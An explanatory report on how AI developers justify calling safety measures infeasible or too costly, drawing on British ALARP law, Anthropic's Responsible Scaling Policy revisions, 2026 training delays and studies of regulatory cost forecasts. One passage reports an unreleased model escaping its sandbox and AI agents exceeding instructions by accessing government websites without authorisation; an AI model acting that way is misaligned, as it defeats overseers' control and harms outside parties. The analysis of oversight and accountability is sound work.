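# Disclosing the evidence behind claims that an AI safety measure is infeasible or too costly

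## What does it mean to call a safety measure infeasible or too costly?

An infeasibility claim is a developer's statement that it cannot carry out a safety measure, cannot do so in time, or would have to pay too much for it. Firms in many regulated industries make such claims when a rule, or a promise of their own, would otherwise require them to act. AI developers make them about safety thresholds, which are the levels of risk or protection a system must meet before the developer trains, uses or releases it. The developer usually holds most of the evidence, so the claim is hard for outsiders to check.

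*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that 16 companies committed at a 2024 summit in South Korea to set out thresholds above which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If a company's model crosses such a threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company can hold the model back, or it can call the safeguards infeasible and relax the threshold. This choice is also relevant to Anthropic's rewriting of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules on when a model needs stronger protection.

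Whether "out of reach" is a good reason depends on what the company means by it. The phrase can mean at least five different things, and evidence that would settle one of these claims is often irrelevant to another.

### Five claims

The most sweeping claim is that a measure is technically infeasible, meaning that no existing or foreseeable technology can carry it out. Records of serious attempts and why they failed support such a claim, while a single working example refutes it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on how developers should argue that an AI system is safe, includes a small example. In its illustration, developers cannot completely prevent a model from learning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training text, because there is so much text. Developers could provide evidence on this by filtering out the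 dangerous material, training the model, and measuring what it still knows. Even if the claim is true, it excuses them only from that one measure. The paper goes on to propose others, such as training the model on human ratings of its answers and then adding further guardrails.

"We cannot do it in time" is a different kind of claim, because spending more can often make the work faster. A schedule supports the claim if it shows which tasks must be done in sequence and which of those extra staff or money would not shorten. A critic should ask who chose the deadline. If it is a release date that the company picked, the claim is really about the cost of delay. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, allows a firm to count production that it permanently loses, but little more than the interest on production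 that it only defers. For example, oil left in the field while engineers work on the platform can still be extracted later. An AI company would reply that a model held back for six months loses value because rivals' models overtake it. That may well be right, but the company should then be able to estimate the revenue it would permanently lose.

A developer may also accept that the measure is possible but say that it costs more than it is worth. Supporting this claim takes an itemised cost and an estimate of the harm avoided, and AI developers have weak evidence for the estimate. Koessler and colleagues point out that there is little data from past incidents, so estimates of AI risk have to depend on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. But a developer that says the cost outweighs the benefit is claiming to know roughly how large the benefit is, so a critic may fairly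 ask for its estimate.

A firm may also claim that it cannot itself afford the measure. Its accounts and loan terms would support this claim, and signs that it could raise the money, or is spending as much on things it could postpone, would count against it. The British regulator HSE does not treat a firm's ability to pay as a legitimate factor, on the ground that it must give all firms a level playing field. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) takes the same position in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. If ability to pay counted, a firm short of cash would be allowed to run larger risks with other people's lives than a rich one.

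Finally, a firm may say that it could bear the cost only if its competitors did too. The relevant evidence is how many customers would leave, and over what difference in price or speed. If rivals already have the measure in place, the claim fails. If the firm has publicly asked for a rule that binds everyone, the claim gains some credibility, but it is then an argument for the common rule, and hardly one for going without the measure. The fact that no competitor has adopted the measure proves little. HSE warns its inspectors that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short of what the law requires.

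This last claim is that the measure costs more when one firm acts alone. It is easily confused with the marginal risk argument, which is that the measure achieves less because one developer's system adds little to the risk that rivals' systems already pose. Koessler and colleagues warn that if every company reasons this way, counting its competitors' expected systems as part of the background, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

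### Where cost enters the decision

Cost can influence a safety decision when somebody sets the threshold, when the developer chooses a measure to meet it, and when the developer wants to depart from it. These stages are easy to confuse, and a developer that confuses them may count the same cost twice.

A regulator or company that considers the cost of safeguards when setting a risk threshold will accept more risk. Koessler and colleagues describe a common alternative from other industries, setting two thresholds. Above the upper threshold, the risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. In the British nuclear industry, the upper threshold for a member of the public is a one in 10,000 chance of death per plant per year, and the risk counts as "broadly acceptable"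 below one in a million.

In the simplest arrangement that Koessler and colleagues consider, a company may choose any measure that brings the risk under the threshold, so it can choose the cheapest. HSE instead requires the firm to choose the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk, among all those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate. On HSE's reading of the law, a firm may not choose a less protective option even if it is significantly cheaper.

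Departing from a threshold already set is the most delicate of the three. Koessler and colleagues argue that one reason to fix a threshold in advance is that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and a developer that cites cost after its model has crossed the threshold is reasoning in hindsight. Relaxing a safety measure can still be legitimate. Under HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its staff, an employer that has voluntarily gone beyond the accepted standard may drop back to it, and sound evidence that a hazard is less dangerous than people thought can justify lighter controls. In both cases, however, somebody other than the firm has examined the standard it adopts. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI does not have the established regulations and standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements, so a developer that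 relaxes its own threshold is likely to replace it with another of its own choosing.

The cost of a measure also depends on when a developer considers it. HSE accepts that a measure which is reasonable in a new plant may not be reasonable in an old one, because retrofitting costs more than designing the measure in. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety arguments for AI concentrate on deployment and neglect the decisions before and during training. If they are right, some safeguards will be too expensive at release because nobody estimated their cost earlier. The developer's claim that they are too costly would then be true, but only because of its own failure to consider them in time.

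### Three legal standards and one measure

Laws that allow cost as an excuse do so under roughly three standards.

A law that demands whatever is "feasible" requires a safety measure if the technology exists or is foreseeable and the firm or the industry can pay for it and stay viable (economic feasibility), regardless of how the cost compares with the benefit. A cost-benefit test requires a measure whenever its benefits exceed its costs.

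"Reasonably practicable" falls between them and is the core of British safety law. Specialists speak of reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The definition comes from a 1949 judgment about the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice in money, time or trouble, and escapes the duty only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. ONR summarises this as two questions for the firm: what more could it do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it do it?

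As a formula, the firm may refuse the measure only if

C > k × Δp × H

where C is the cost of the measure, Δp the reduction in the probability of harm, H the size of the harm in money, and k the disproportion factor, the number of times by which cost may exceed benefit before the excess becomes gross. Setting k to 1 gives the plain balance. The feasibility standard drops the right-hand side and puts in its place whatever the industry can bear.

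In HSE's example, an explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. At the values HSE used in 2003 (about £1.34 million for a death, £300 for a slight injury), the harm, H, is about £37.1 million. The chance of the explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year and the plant will run for 25 years, so a measure that removed the risk entirely would have a Δp of 0.00025 and a benefit of £9,283. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely, and at 10 the firm might have to spend up to about £93,000.

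| Standard | The firm may refuse if | Most it must spend on this risk |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of costs and benefits | cost exceeds benefit | £9,283 |
| Reasonably practicable, with k = 10 | cost exceeds ten times the benefit | about £93,000 |
| Feasible | the technology is out of reach, or the industry could not pay and stay viable | whatever the industry can bear |

Suppose the measure costs £50,000. A firm could refuse it under the plain balance but would have to install it under either of the other standards, assuming the industry can pay. At £200,000, the firm could also refuse under "reasonably practicable", and only the feasibility standard would still require the measure. The feasibility standard can also be more lenient than HSE's test. If £50,000 a plant would bankrupt a struggling industry, the feasibility standard might excuse every firm, whereas HSE's test would still depend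 on whether the cost was disproportionate.

The cost limit depends heavily on k, which has no fixed value. HSE says it has no algorithm for the factor and reports rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. With a factor of 2, the limit in the explosion example falls to about £18,600, and the £50,000 measure is no longer compulsory. Uncertainty in the other inputs makes a refusal harder to justify. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, HSE does not find a refusal compelling when the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, unless the firm has already used the extreme value. With that uncertainty and a k of 10, the measure in the explosion example would have to cost nearly £280,000 before the firm's refusal was convincing.

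The formula is difficult to apply to AI because H may be infinite. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model carries even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty, but it is hard to see how. If H is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite for any probability above zero, so no cost could be grossly disproportionate to it. ALARP helps only after somebody has made the difficult judgement of putting a finite figure on the catastrophe.

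The British test is under dispute. HSE is reviewing its 2001 guidelines for inspectors. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025), a note from a law firm that lobbied for a change, reports that in 2011 a judge in the UK's highest court called gross disproportion an unjustified gloss on the statute. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation proposed a test of proportionality instead. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and aims to finish by the end of 2026. The government complains that the industry and its regulators have become too cautious. It cites a target of 0.02 millisieverts for public radiation exposure from nuclear sites, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 a year from all sources. The government wants reactors built quickly,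 but its worry is fair, because applying a large k to a tiny risk can still buy very little safety for the money.

### Why the developer knows more, and what it gains

The developer knows C, the cost of the safeguard, better than the other quantities in the formula. That cost consists of the developer's engineering hours and computing time, a slower or less helpful product, and perhaps a later launch. Outsiders see little of this unless the developer reports it. Even a regulator with long experience of an industry can lack this information. NERA Economic Consulting's *Economic impact of ONR regulation*, a study of the nuclear regulator, lists "improving ONR's knowledge of the costs imposed by regulatory decisions" alongside refining its guidance on gross disproportion.

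Knowledge of the risk is more evenly spread between companies and governments. Koessler and colleagues write that companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence on malicious actors and society's weak points. Neither can estimate a safeguard's benefit well on its own.

In the explosion example, the firm can save money by overstating the cost. The measure really costs £50,000, and at a factor of 10 the firm must install it. If the firm reports £100,000 and nobody can check, the reported cost is over the limit and the firm keeps its £50,000. Halving the risk estimate would have the same effect. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates, which are easy to defend because the subject is uncertain. Neither kind of misestimate requires anyone to lie. Engineers pricing something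 that nobody has built before, for example, will probably add a margin for error, and their managers have little reason to remove it.

HSE's rules on admissible costs exclude several ways of inflating the figure. A firm may not use the price of a more elaborate version of the measure than it needs, include spending on things it is doing for other reasons, count costs that fall on other people, or leave out the savings that the measure brings. For example, an AI developer that protects its model against theft also protects its most valuable trade secret, and on HSE's reasoning it should subtract that commercial gain from the cost of the measure.

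A developer that already has the safeguard in place has an incentive to tell the regulator that it is cheap, because a rule requiring it would cost rivals more than it would cost the developer. Its estimate is a useful check on its rivals' estimates, which may be too high, but its own may be too low.

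## What have AI developers claimed, and what evidence have they published?

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped a promise to hold its models back until it had strong enough safeguards for them. One reason it gave was that a company could not meet the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic and the man who led the change both explained it at length, so outsiders can examine this infeasibility claim unusually closely, although the explanations contain very few numbers. Later that year Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted delays for safety reasons, which is evidence of how much delay a developer can bear.

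### The promise and its escape clause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would put a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

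In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund quote Anthropic's earlier description of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready. But a footnote in the 2023 version allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 the exception was much wider, and Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

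The promise, as written, already depended on what rivals did. Williams and Freund report that many people still thought it was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

### What changed in versions 3.0 and 3.4

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, has a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

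The most important safeguard to end up in the industry column is protection against theft by states. RAND, an American research organisation, grades security from SL1 to SL5 by how capable an attacker it can stop from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic now recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help create novel biological weapons or automate AI research. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy called this the ASL-4 security standard and made it a commitment.

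Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. It still separates company plans from industry recommendations, but some of the thresholds have changed.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, unless the escape clause applies | No general promise to pause; delay in some cases that depend on rivals | As in 3.0, with a statement that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases |
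| Security against state-backed theft | A commitment at the higher levels | Recommended to the industry | Recommended to the industry |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Model substantially helps a moderately resourced state programme | Model significantly helps, for example, an expert-backed team to cause damage far beyond COVID-19 | Model replaces scarce world-leading specialists, for weapons at least comparable to COVID-19 in their effects |
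| Automated AI research | Model does the work of an entry-level researcher; a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration | Model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation |

For the automated research threshold, the industry recommendation specifies an outcome, which is that a developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing the model would not make even a team backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's plan consists mostly of activities, such as "moonshot" research projects on security, central logs of all critical development work, and tests of how its models behave. Anthropic could complete all of them and still be well short of SL4. Williams and Freund stress, however, that Anthropic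 did not lower any existing safeguard, and it still promises at least ASL-3 protection whatever its rivals do.

Version 3.4 also changed the research threshold. Anthropic would not count it as crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace the same. Anthropic explains that the threshold should mark the onset of dramatic self-improvement by AI systems and has been hard to define. This explanation is reasonable and unrelated to cost. But a developer can delay an expensive measure by changing the threshold that triggers it, so someone checking infeasibility claims would need to examine such changes too.

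### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the higher levels were very hard for one company to meet. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, went further in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). The post makes several claims about feasibility, some better supported than others.

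Karnofsky's most specific claim is that Anthropic has no plausible way to achieve protection against state-backed thieves within two years except by pausing development, "potentially for years", or by giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the higher thresholds in that time, and people generally understood the old policy to require such protection by then. He may be right, but he publishes no schedule showing which tasks take so long or which could be shortened with more staff. The deadline also depends on how fast Anthropic expects its own models to improve, so the claim is really about the drawbacks of slowing down.

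Karnofsky and Anthropic also both rely on a statement by RAND that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. This is their best outside evidence, but the measure Anthropic names in its industry recommendations is SL4, not SL5. Anthropic quotes the statement only to illustrate how hard the higher levels are, and neither it nor Karnofsky publishes a comparable assessment of SL4. RAND's statement also leaves open that a company could reach SL5 with government help, so a reader would want to know whether Anthropic asked for that help and what answer it got.

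Karnofsky also claims that some safeguards cost more than they are worth. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain", and fears that measures with huge costs and modest benefits will produce a backlash against safety work. This principle is sensible, and even the British test of gross disproportion would excuse a firm from a measure that fitted this description. But he estimates neither the pain nor the risk reduction for SL4, so nobody can tell whether SL4 fits it. Neither he nor Anthropic claims that the company lacks the money.

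Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while its rivals continued, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. This combines the marginal risk argument, that pausing would achieve little, with a claim that Anthropic would lose its competitive position. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky is confident that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, but he declines to name them in his post.

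An earlier change shows why it matters which kind of claim a company makes. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It wrote in its changelog that protection against them was not warranted, because the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model and few employees could steal one. Karnofsky later wrote that stopping skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. Both explanations may be true, but someone checking the changelog's explanation would study how an attack might happen and would not learn that time was also short.

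### Pressure on the risk assessment

Karnofsky says that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company. He therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he confirms, as an insider, the incentive to underestimate risk that Koessler and colleagues warned about.

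Anthropic's solution was to remove the consequence attached to the assessment. Karnofsky argues that staff can be more honest in a report that describes the risk, whatever it is, than in one that must show the company has met a standard. Anthropic could instead have kept the consequence and let someone with no stake in the answer do the assessment. It says there are no well-established organisations for reviewing its reports, and it requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund respond that Anthropic could do more to help create such organisations, for instance by committing to work with them.

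Governments also risk circular reasoning when they look to the companies for evidence of what is feasible. Karnofsky observes that policymakers "care enormously" about which safety practices would not unduly slow the industry, and that it is much easier to require a practice developers already follow. He concludes that companies should adopt more good practices voluntarily. But this also means that when every leading developer declines to adopt SL4, regulators can take its absence as proof that it is impractical.

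### Missing figures

ASL-3 gives the best evidence of what safeguards cost, because Anthropic has actually put it in place. The company writes that it did so alone and "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It does not give the amount. Karnofsky describes the work involved, which included building filters into the systems that serve customers, keeping those filters cheap to run, dealing with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, deciding who should be exempt, and getting partner companies to run the same filters. A reader learns what kinds of cost there were but cannot add them up. (Some developers have published running costs for individual safeguards, which is a matter for the next section.)

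The higher levels are worse documented. The policy, the announcement and Karnofsky's post contain no estimates of what SL4 would cost, how many engineers it would take, how much revenue a month's delay would lose, or how far Anthropic would fall behind.

Anthropic may have had no such estimate when it made its promises. Karnofsky admits that the original goals came from "abstract views" of what would make the risk low rather than from what was achievable. He had assumed that companies knew better than he did what they could manage and would object to goals they couldn't meet. Feakins and colleagues complain that developers leave safety decisions until too late, and this looks like an example. If Anthropic had costed the higher levels in 2023, it could have objected then or started work sooner.

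Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff or a minimum investment for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of safety targets it now publishes. Anthropic grades its own progress on these targets and does not treat them as hard commitments, though it promises to try not to make them less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". A published budget would help outsiders judge whether the company had missed a target because it was difficult or because it had hardly tried.

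### Was the change justified?

Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published soon after the change, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. The essay also asks whether Anthropic benefited from people who acted on those promises. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, but he objects to the assumption that loosening a commitment is bad in itself and wants people to judge the change on its merits.

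Williams and Freund at first took a rather negative view of Anthropic's decision to drop the promise, but later saw it more positively. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. Using the escape clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own model added little risk, even if that was false. They prefer dropping the promise openly, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

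I think this is a persuasive defence of Anthropic's candour, but it does not show that SL4 is infeasible, because a company can be honest about not doing something it could do.

Williams and Freund also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push hard for rules that bind everyone, and that Anthropic did less than its own reasoning implied it should. One commenter on Karnofsky's post said the weaker commitments saddened them less than what they saw as his shirking of responsibility for regulation. This criticism is directly relevant to how credible Anthropic's claim about competition is.

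The change may also influence other companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and by early 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted them. Williams and Freund fear that some of these companies will cite Anthropic's retreat to justify weakening their own commitments, without publishing anything in return.

### What Anthropic must show when it points to rivals

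Version 3.4 sets rules for the marginal risk argument, in which Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk that other systems unavoidably pose. If Anthropic makes this argument after concluding that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, it must add an analysis to its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months.

In the analysis, Anthropic must compare the capabilities and safeguards of its current and future models with those of relevant competitors, as far as it knows them, and explain how the comparison affected its view of the risk. It must also describe any benefits of keeping its existing models or building more capable ones, including any contribution to safety research. It must report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

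The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. If the marginal risk argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, must also explicitly approve it. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when one of its models poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. This rule is valuable because it stops the company from calling a dangerous model safe by pointing to its rivals' recklessness.

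However, the rules do not require Anthropic to state how much time and money a safeguard it forgoes would have taken. The board and the trust could receive a complete analysis and approve an exception without knowing whether SL4 would take six months or six years, or what share of revenue it would consume.

The comparison with competitors will often be weak too. Karnofsky writes that it is very hard for Anthropic to know what safeguards its competitors have, and to some extent even what their models can do, particularly models they use only internally. If several developers make the argument at once, each will be guessing about the others. A regulator that received all their reports could at least see that they were citing one another.

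Some of Anthropic's other commitments also depend on its competitors but demand more of it. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

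Anthropic has also committed to making a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it could do so at "comparable (or lower) effort or cost", though it will not necessarily delay a model to do this. To apply the rule properly, Anthropic would need to know what the rival had spent.

### The delays of late 2026

In February, Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe a policy like this would make any leading AI company slow down significantly and unilaterally. Within the year, two of these companies had delayed important models.

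OpenAI acted first, after serious incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most advanced models until it had additional safeguards. On 28 September it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

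Anthropic's delay is more revealing because the company says no incident forced it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the main training of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the delay may grow if Amodei is not satisfied with progress by January. He acknowledged that holding models back had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

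Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that dozens of technical employees had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others were following. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and had set up restricted computing clusters to make model weights harder to steal. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. If "a few" means three, Anthropic was giving up about half of such a lead. The press reports give no dollar figure for the delay.

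This partly undermines the February claim. It shows that a leading developer can stop its largest training run for weeks and expect to survive, and that extra time and staff can improve the security of model weights. It does not show that the company could bear a pause of years, which Karnofsky thought state-proof security might require. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued during the pause and would make up for part of the lost time. In early December it was too soon to know whether rivals had gained from the delay. If Anthropic records what it lost and how much its security improved, it will have the kind of data that was missing in February.

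In the same essay, Amodei called it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. These are mostly reasons why a pause would be undesirable. Only the first has much to do with feasibility, since authoritarian states might refuse to join a pause. He added that if Anthropic ever stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". By his own account, then, Anthropic could stop, so he must mean that stopping everyone else is infeasible.

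Amodei also gave figures that hint at how much competition matters. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on the capabilities of its successors. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind every developer. He is therefore willing to accept a wait more than four times as long if his rivals must wait too. This supports the claim that delay hurts a developer because its rivals don't delay too, although 14 days is an experiment and other considerations may explain part of the difference. He also proposed that regulators have the power to block the training and release of models whose risks they find unacceptable, which makes it harder to accuse Anthropic of using the collective action problem only as an excuse.

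OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own statement a few hours later. According to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The proposal was for the whole industry and, unlike OpenAI's decisions in August and September, did not commit the company to a new delay.

Anthropic would now find it harder than in February to argue that it cannot pay for better security. It listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay, and raised about $81 billion. Its shareholders may dislike delays, however, and its market value fell from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion by the time of the essay. Investors want to know the cost of holding models back as much as regulators do, so the prospectus and accounts of a listed company are a natural place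 to look for it.

| Claim | Kind | Evidence offered | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated insiders need not be stopped under ASL-3 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Little safety benefit | Reasoning about how attacks would happen | Independent security and biosecurity experts |
| ASL-3 was feasible at reasonable cost (Anthropic, February 2026) | Technical and economic feasibility | Safeguards in use since May 2025; no sum | An auditor with access to Anthropic's accounts |
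| The highest level of security is not currently possible (Anthropic, February 2026) | Technical infeasibility | RAND's statement about SL5; no assessment of SL4 | Outside security engineers and national security agencies |
| Protection from state-backed thieves would mean pausing, potentially for years (Karnofsky, February 2026) | Not possible in time | Personal judgement; no schedule | A reviewer who can see Anthropic's security plans |
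| Some commitments impose huge costs for modest safety benefits (Karnofsky, February 2026) | Cost exceeds benefit | No estimate of either | An auditor, working with independent risk assessors |
| A lone pause could leave the world less safe (Anthropic, February 2026) | Competition and marginal risk | Argument about rivals' behaviour, in a situation that had not yet arisen | A regulator with access to several developers |
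| Stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible (Amodei, reported by KTVU, November 2026) | Collective infeasibility | Argument about authoritarian states | Governments able to negotiate and verify a pause |

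## How accurate have industry's cost and feasibility claims been?

The claims AI developers made in 2026 are too recent to compare with what the safeguards eventually cost. For a few dozen environmental and workplace safety rules in older industries, researchers have compared the cost estimated before each rule took effect with what firms paid afterwards. The estimates were too high more often than too low. But most of the systematic evidence is about regulators' estimates, not industry's, and some costs were below forecast only because firms never fully complied.

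### Regulators' forecasts

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecast and observed costs for 28 rules. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for three. An earlier version from 1999, with the same authors and title, covers 25 rules and gives the result for each.

For that version they consulted more than 50 experts and kept the rules that had both a forecast by a competent regulator and a fairly detailed later study, usually by an independent analyst. They called a forecast accurate if the observed cost fell within its stated range or, when it gave a single figure, within 25% of that figure. They left out industry's forecasts because firms may exaggerate for strategic reasons.

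| What the regulator forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Unit cost (for example, per ton of pollution removed) | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

(The abstract of the 1999 version says that six forecasts of total cost were too low, but six is the count for unit cost.)

The two main American regulators in the sample underestimated unit costs about as often as they overestimated them. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) estimates were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. Those of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, were too high for three, too low for two and accurate for three. Harrington and colleagues found that the regulators overestimated total costs mainly because the rules reduced pollution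 or exposure by less than expected. In four of the 12 cases where the total was too high, compliance differed substantially from what the regulator had assumed.

The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, studied fewer rules in more detail. Its 1995 report, *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health*, examined what firms did and spent in response to eight OSHA rules.

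| Rule | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total (a consultant's figure) | $228–278 million |
| Cotton dust, 1978 | $280 million a year | $83 million a year |
| Lead in secondary smelters, 1978 | $150 million of investment | At most $20 million by early 1994, with air still well above the limit |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Modestly more |
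| Formaldehyde in foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | $6 million a year |
| Grain dust, 1987 | Net cost of $5.9–33.4 million a year | Too little data |
| Sensors on power presses, 1988 | Savings well above costs | Hardly any firm adopted them |
| Platforms on tall buildings, 1989 | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

Harrington and colleagues used several of these case studies, so the two studies are not independent evidence. Other surveys of such comparisons also tend to find that forecasts exceed observed costs in most cases, though averaging across different rules, industries and periods is risky.

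OSHA was much better at judging whether an industry could comply than at predicting the cost. The Office of Technology Assessment found that OSHA had judged technical feasibility correctly for seven of the eight rules and economic feasibility for six. The lead rule was unclear on both counts. OSHA had to show a court that compliance was feasible, so it usually based its cost estimate on a conventional method it could defend, such as more ventilation. Firms were free to find a cheaper method, so a forecast made this way is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

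Regulators also tend to overestimate benefits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites later reviews of 22 environmental rules or requirements by the research organisation Resources for the Future. Regulators had overestimated the benefits of ten by at least 25%, underestimated those of six, and been fairly accurate about the other six. So a rule that costs half as much as forecast isn't necessarily better value than the regulator expected, because its benefits may be smaller too.

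### Industry's own forecasts

The evidence on industry's forecasts is thinner, and most of it comes from individual cases. One broader study, which Harrington and colleagues describe, was done in 1980 by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett. It compared forecasts of spending on pollution control equipment with what whole sectors reported spending. EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% below reported spending to 156% above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Harrington and colleagues think such aggregated data are hard to interpret.

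California's regulator predicted in 1990 that the technology needed to meet the state's rule on low-emission cars would add $170 to the cost of a car. In 1994 it cut its estimate to $114, when an industry estimate was $788. The regulator's 1998 survey put the actual figure at $83. By that figure, the industry estimate was more than nine times the actual cost, and the regulator's 1994 estimate was about 1.4 times. But studies of this rule disagree about whether to count indirect costs, which may account for part of the gap.

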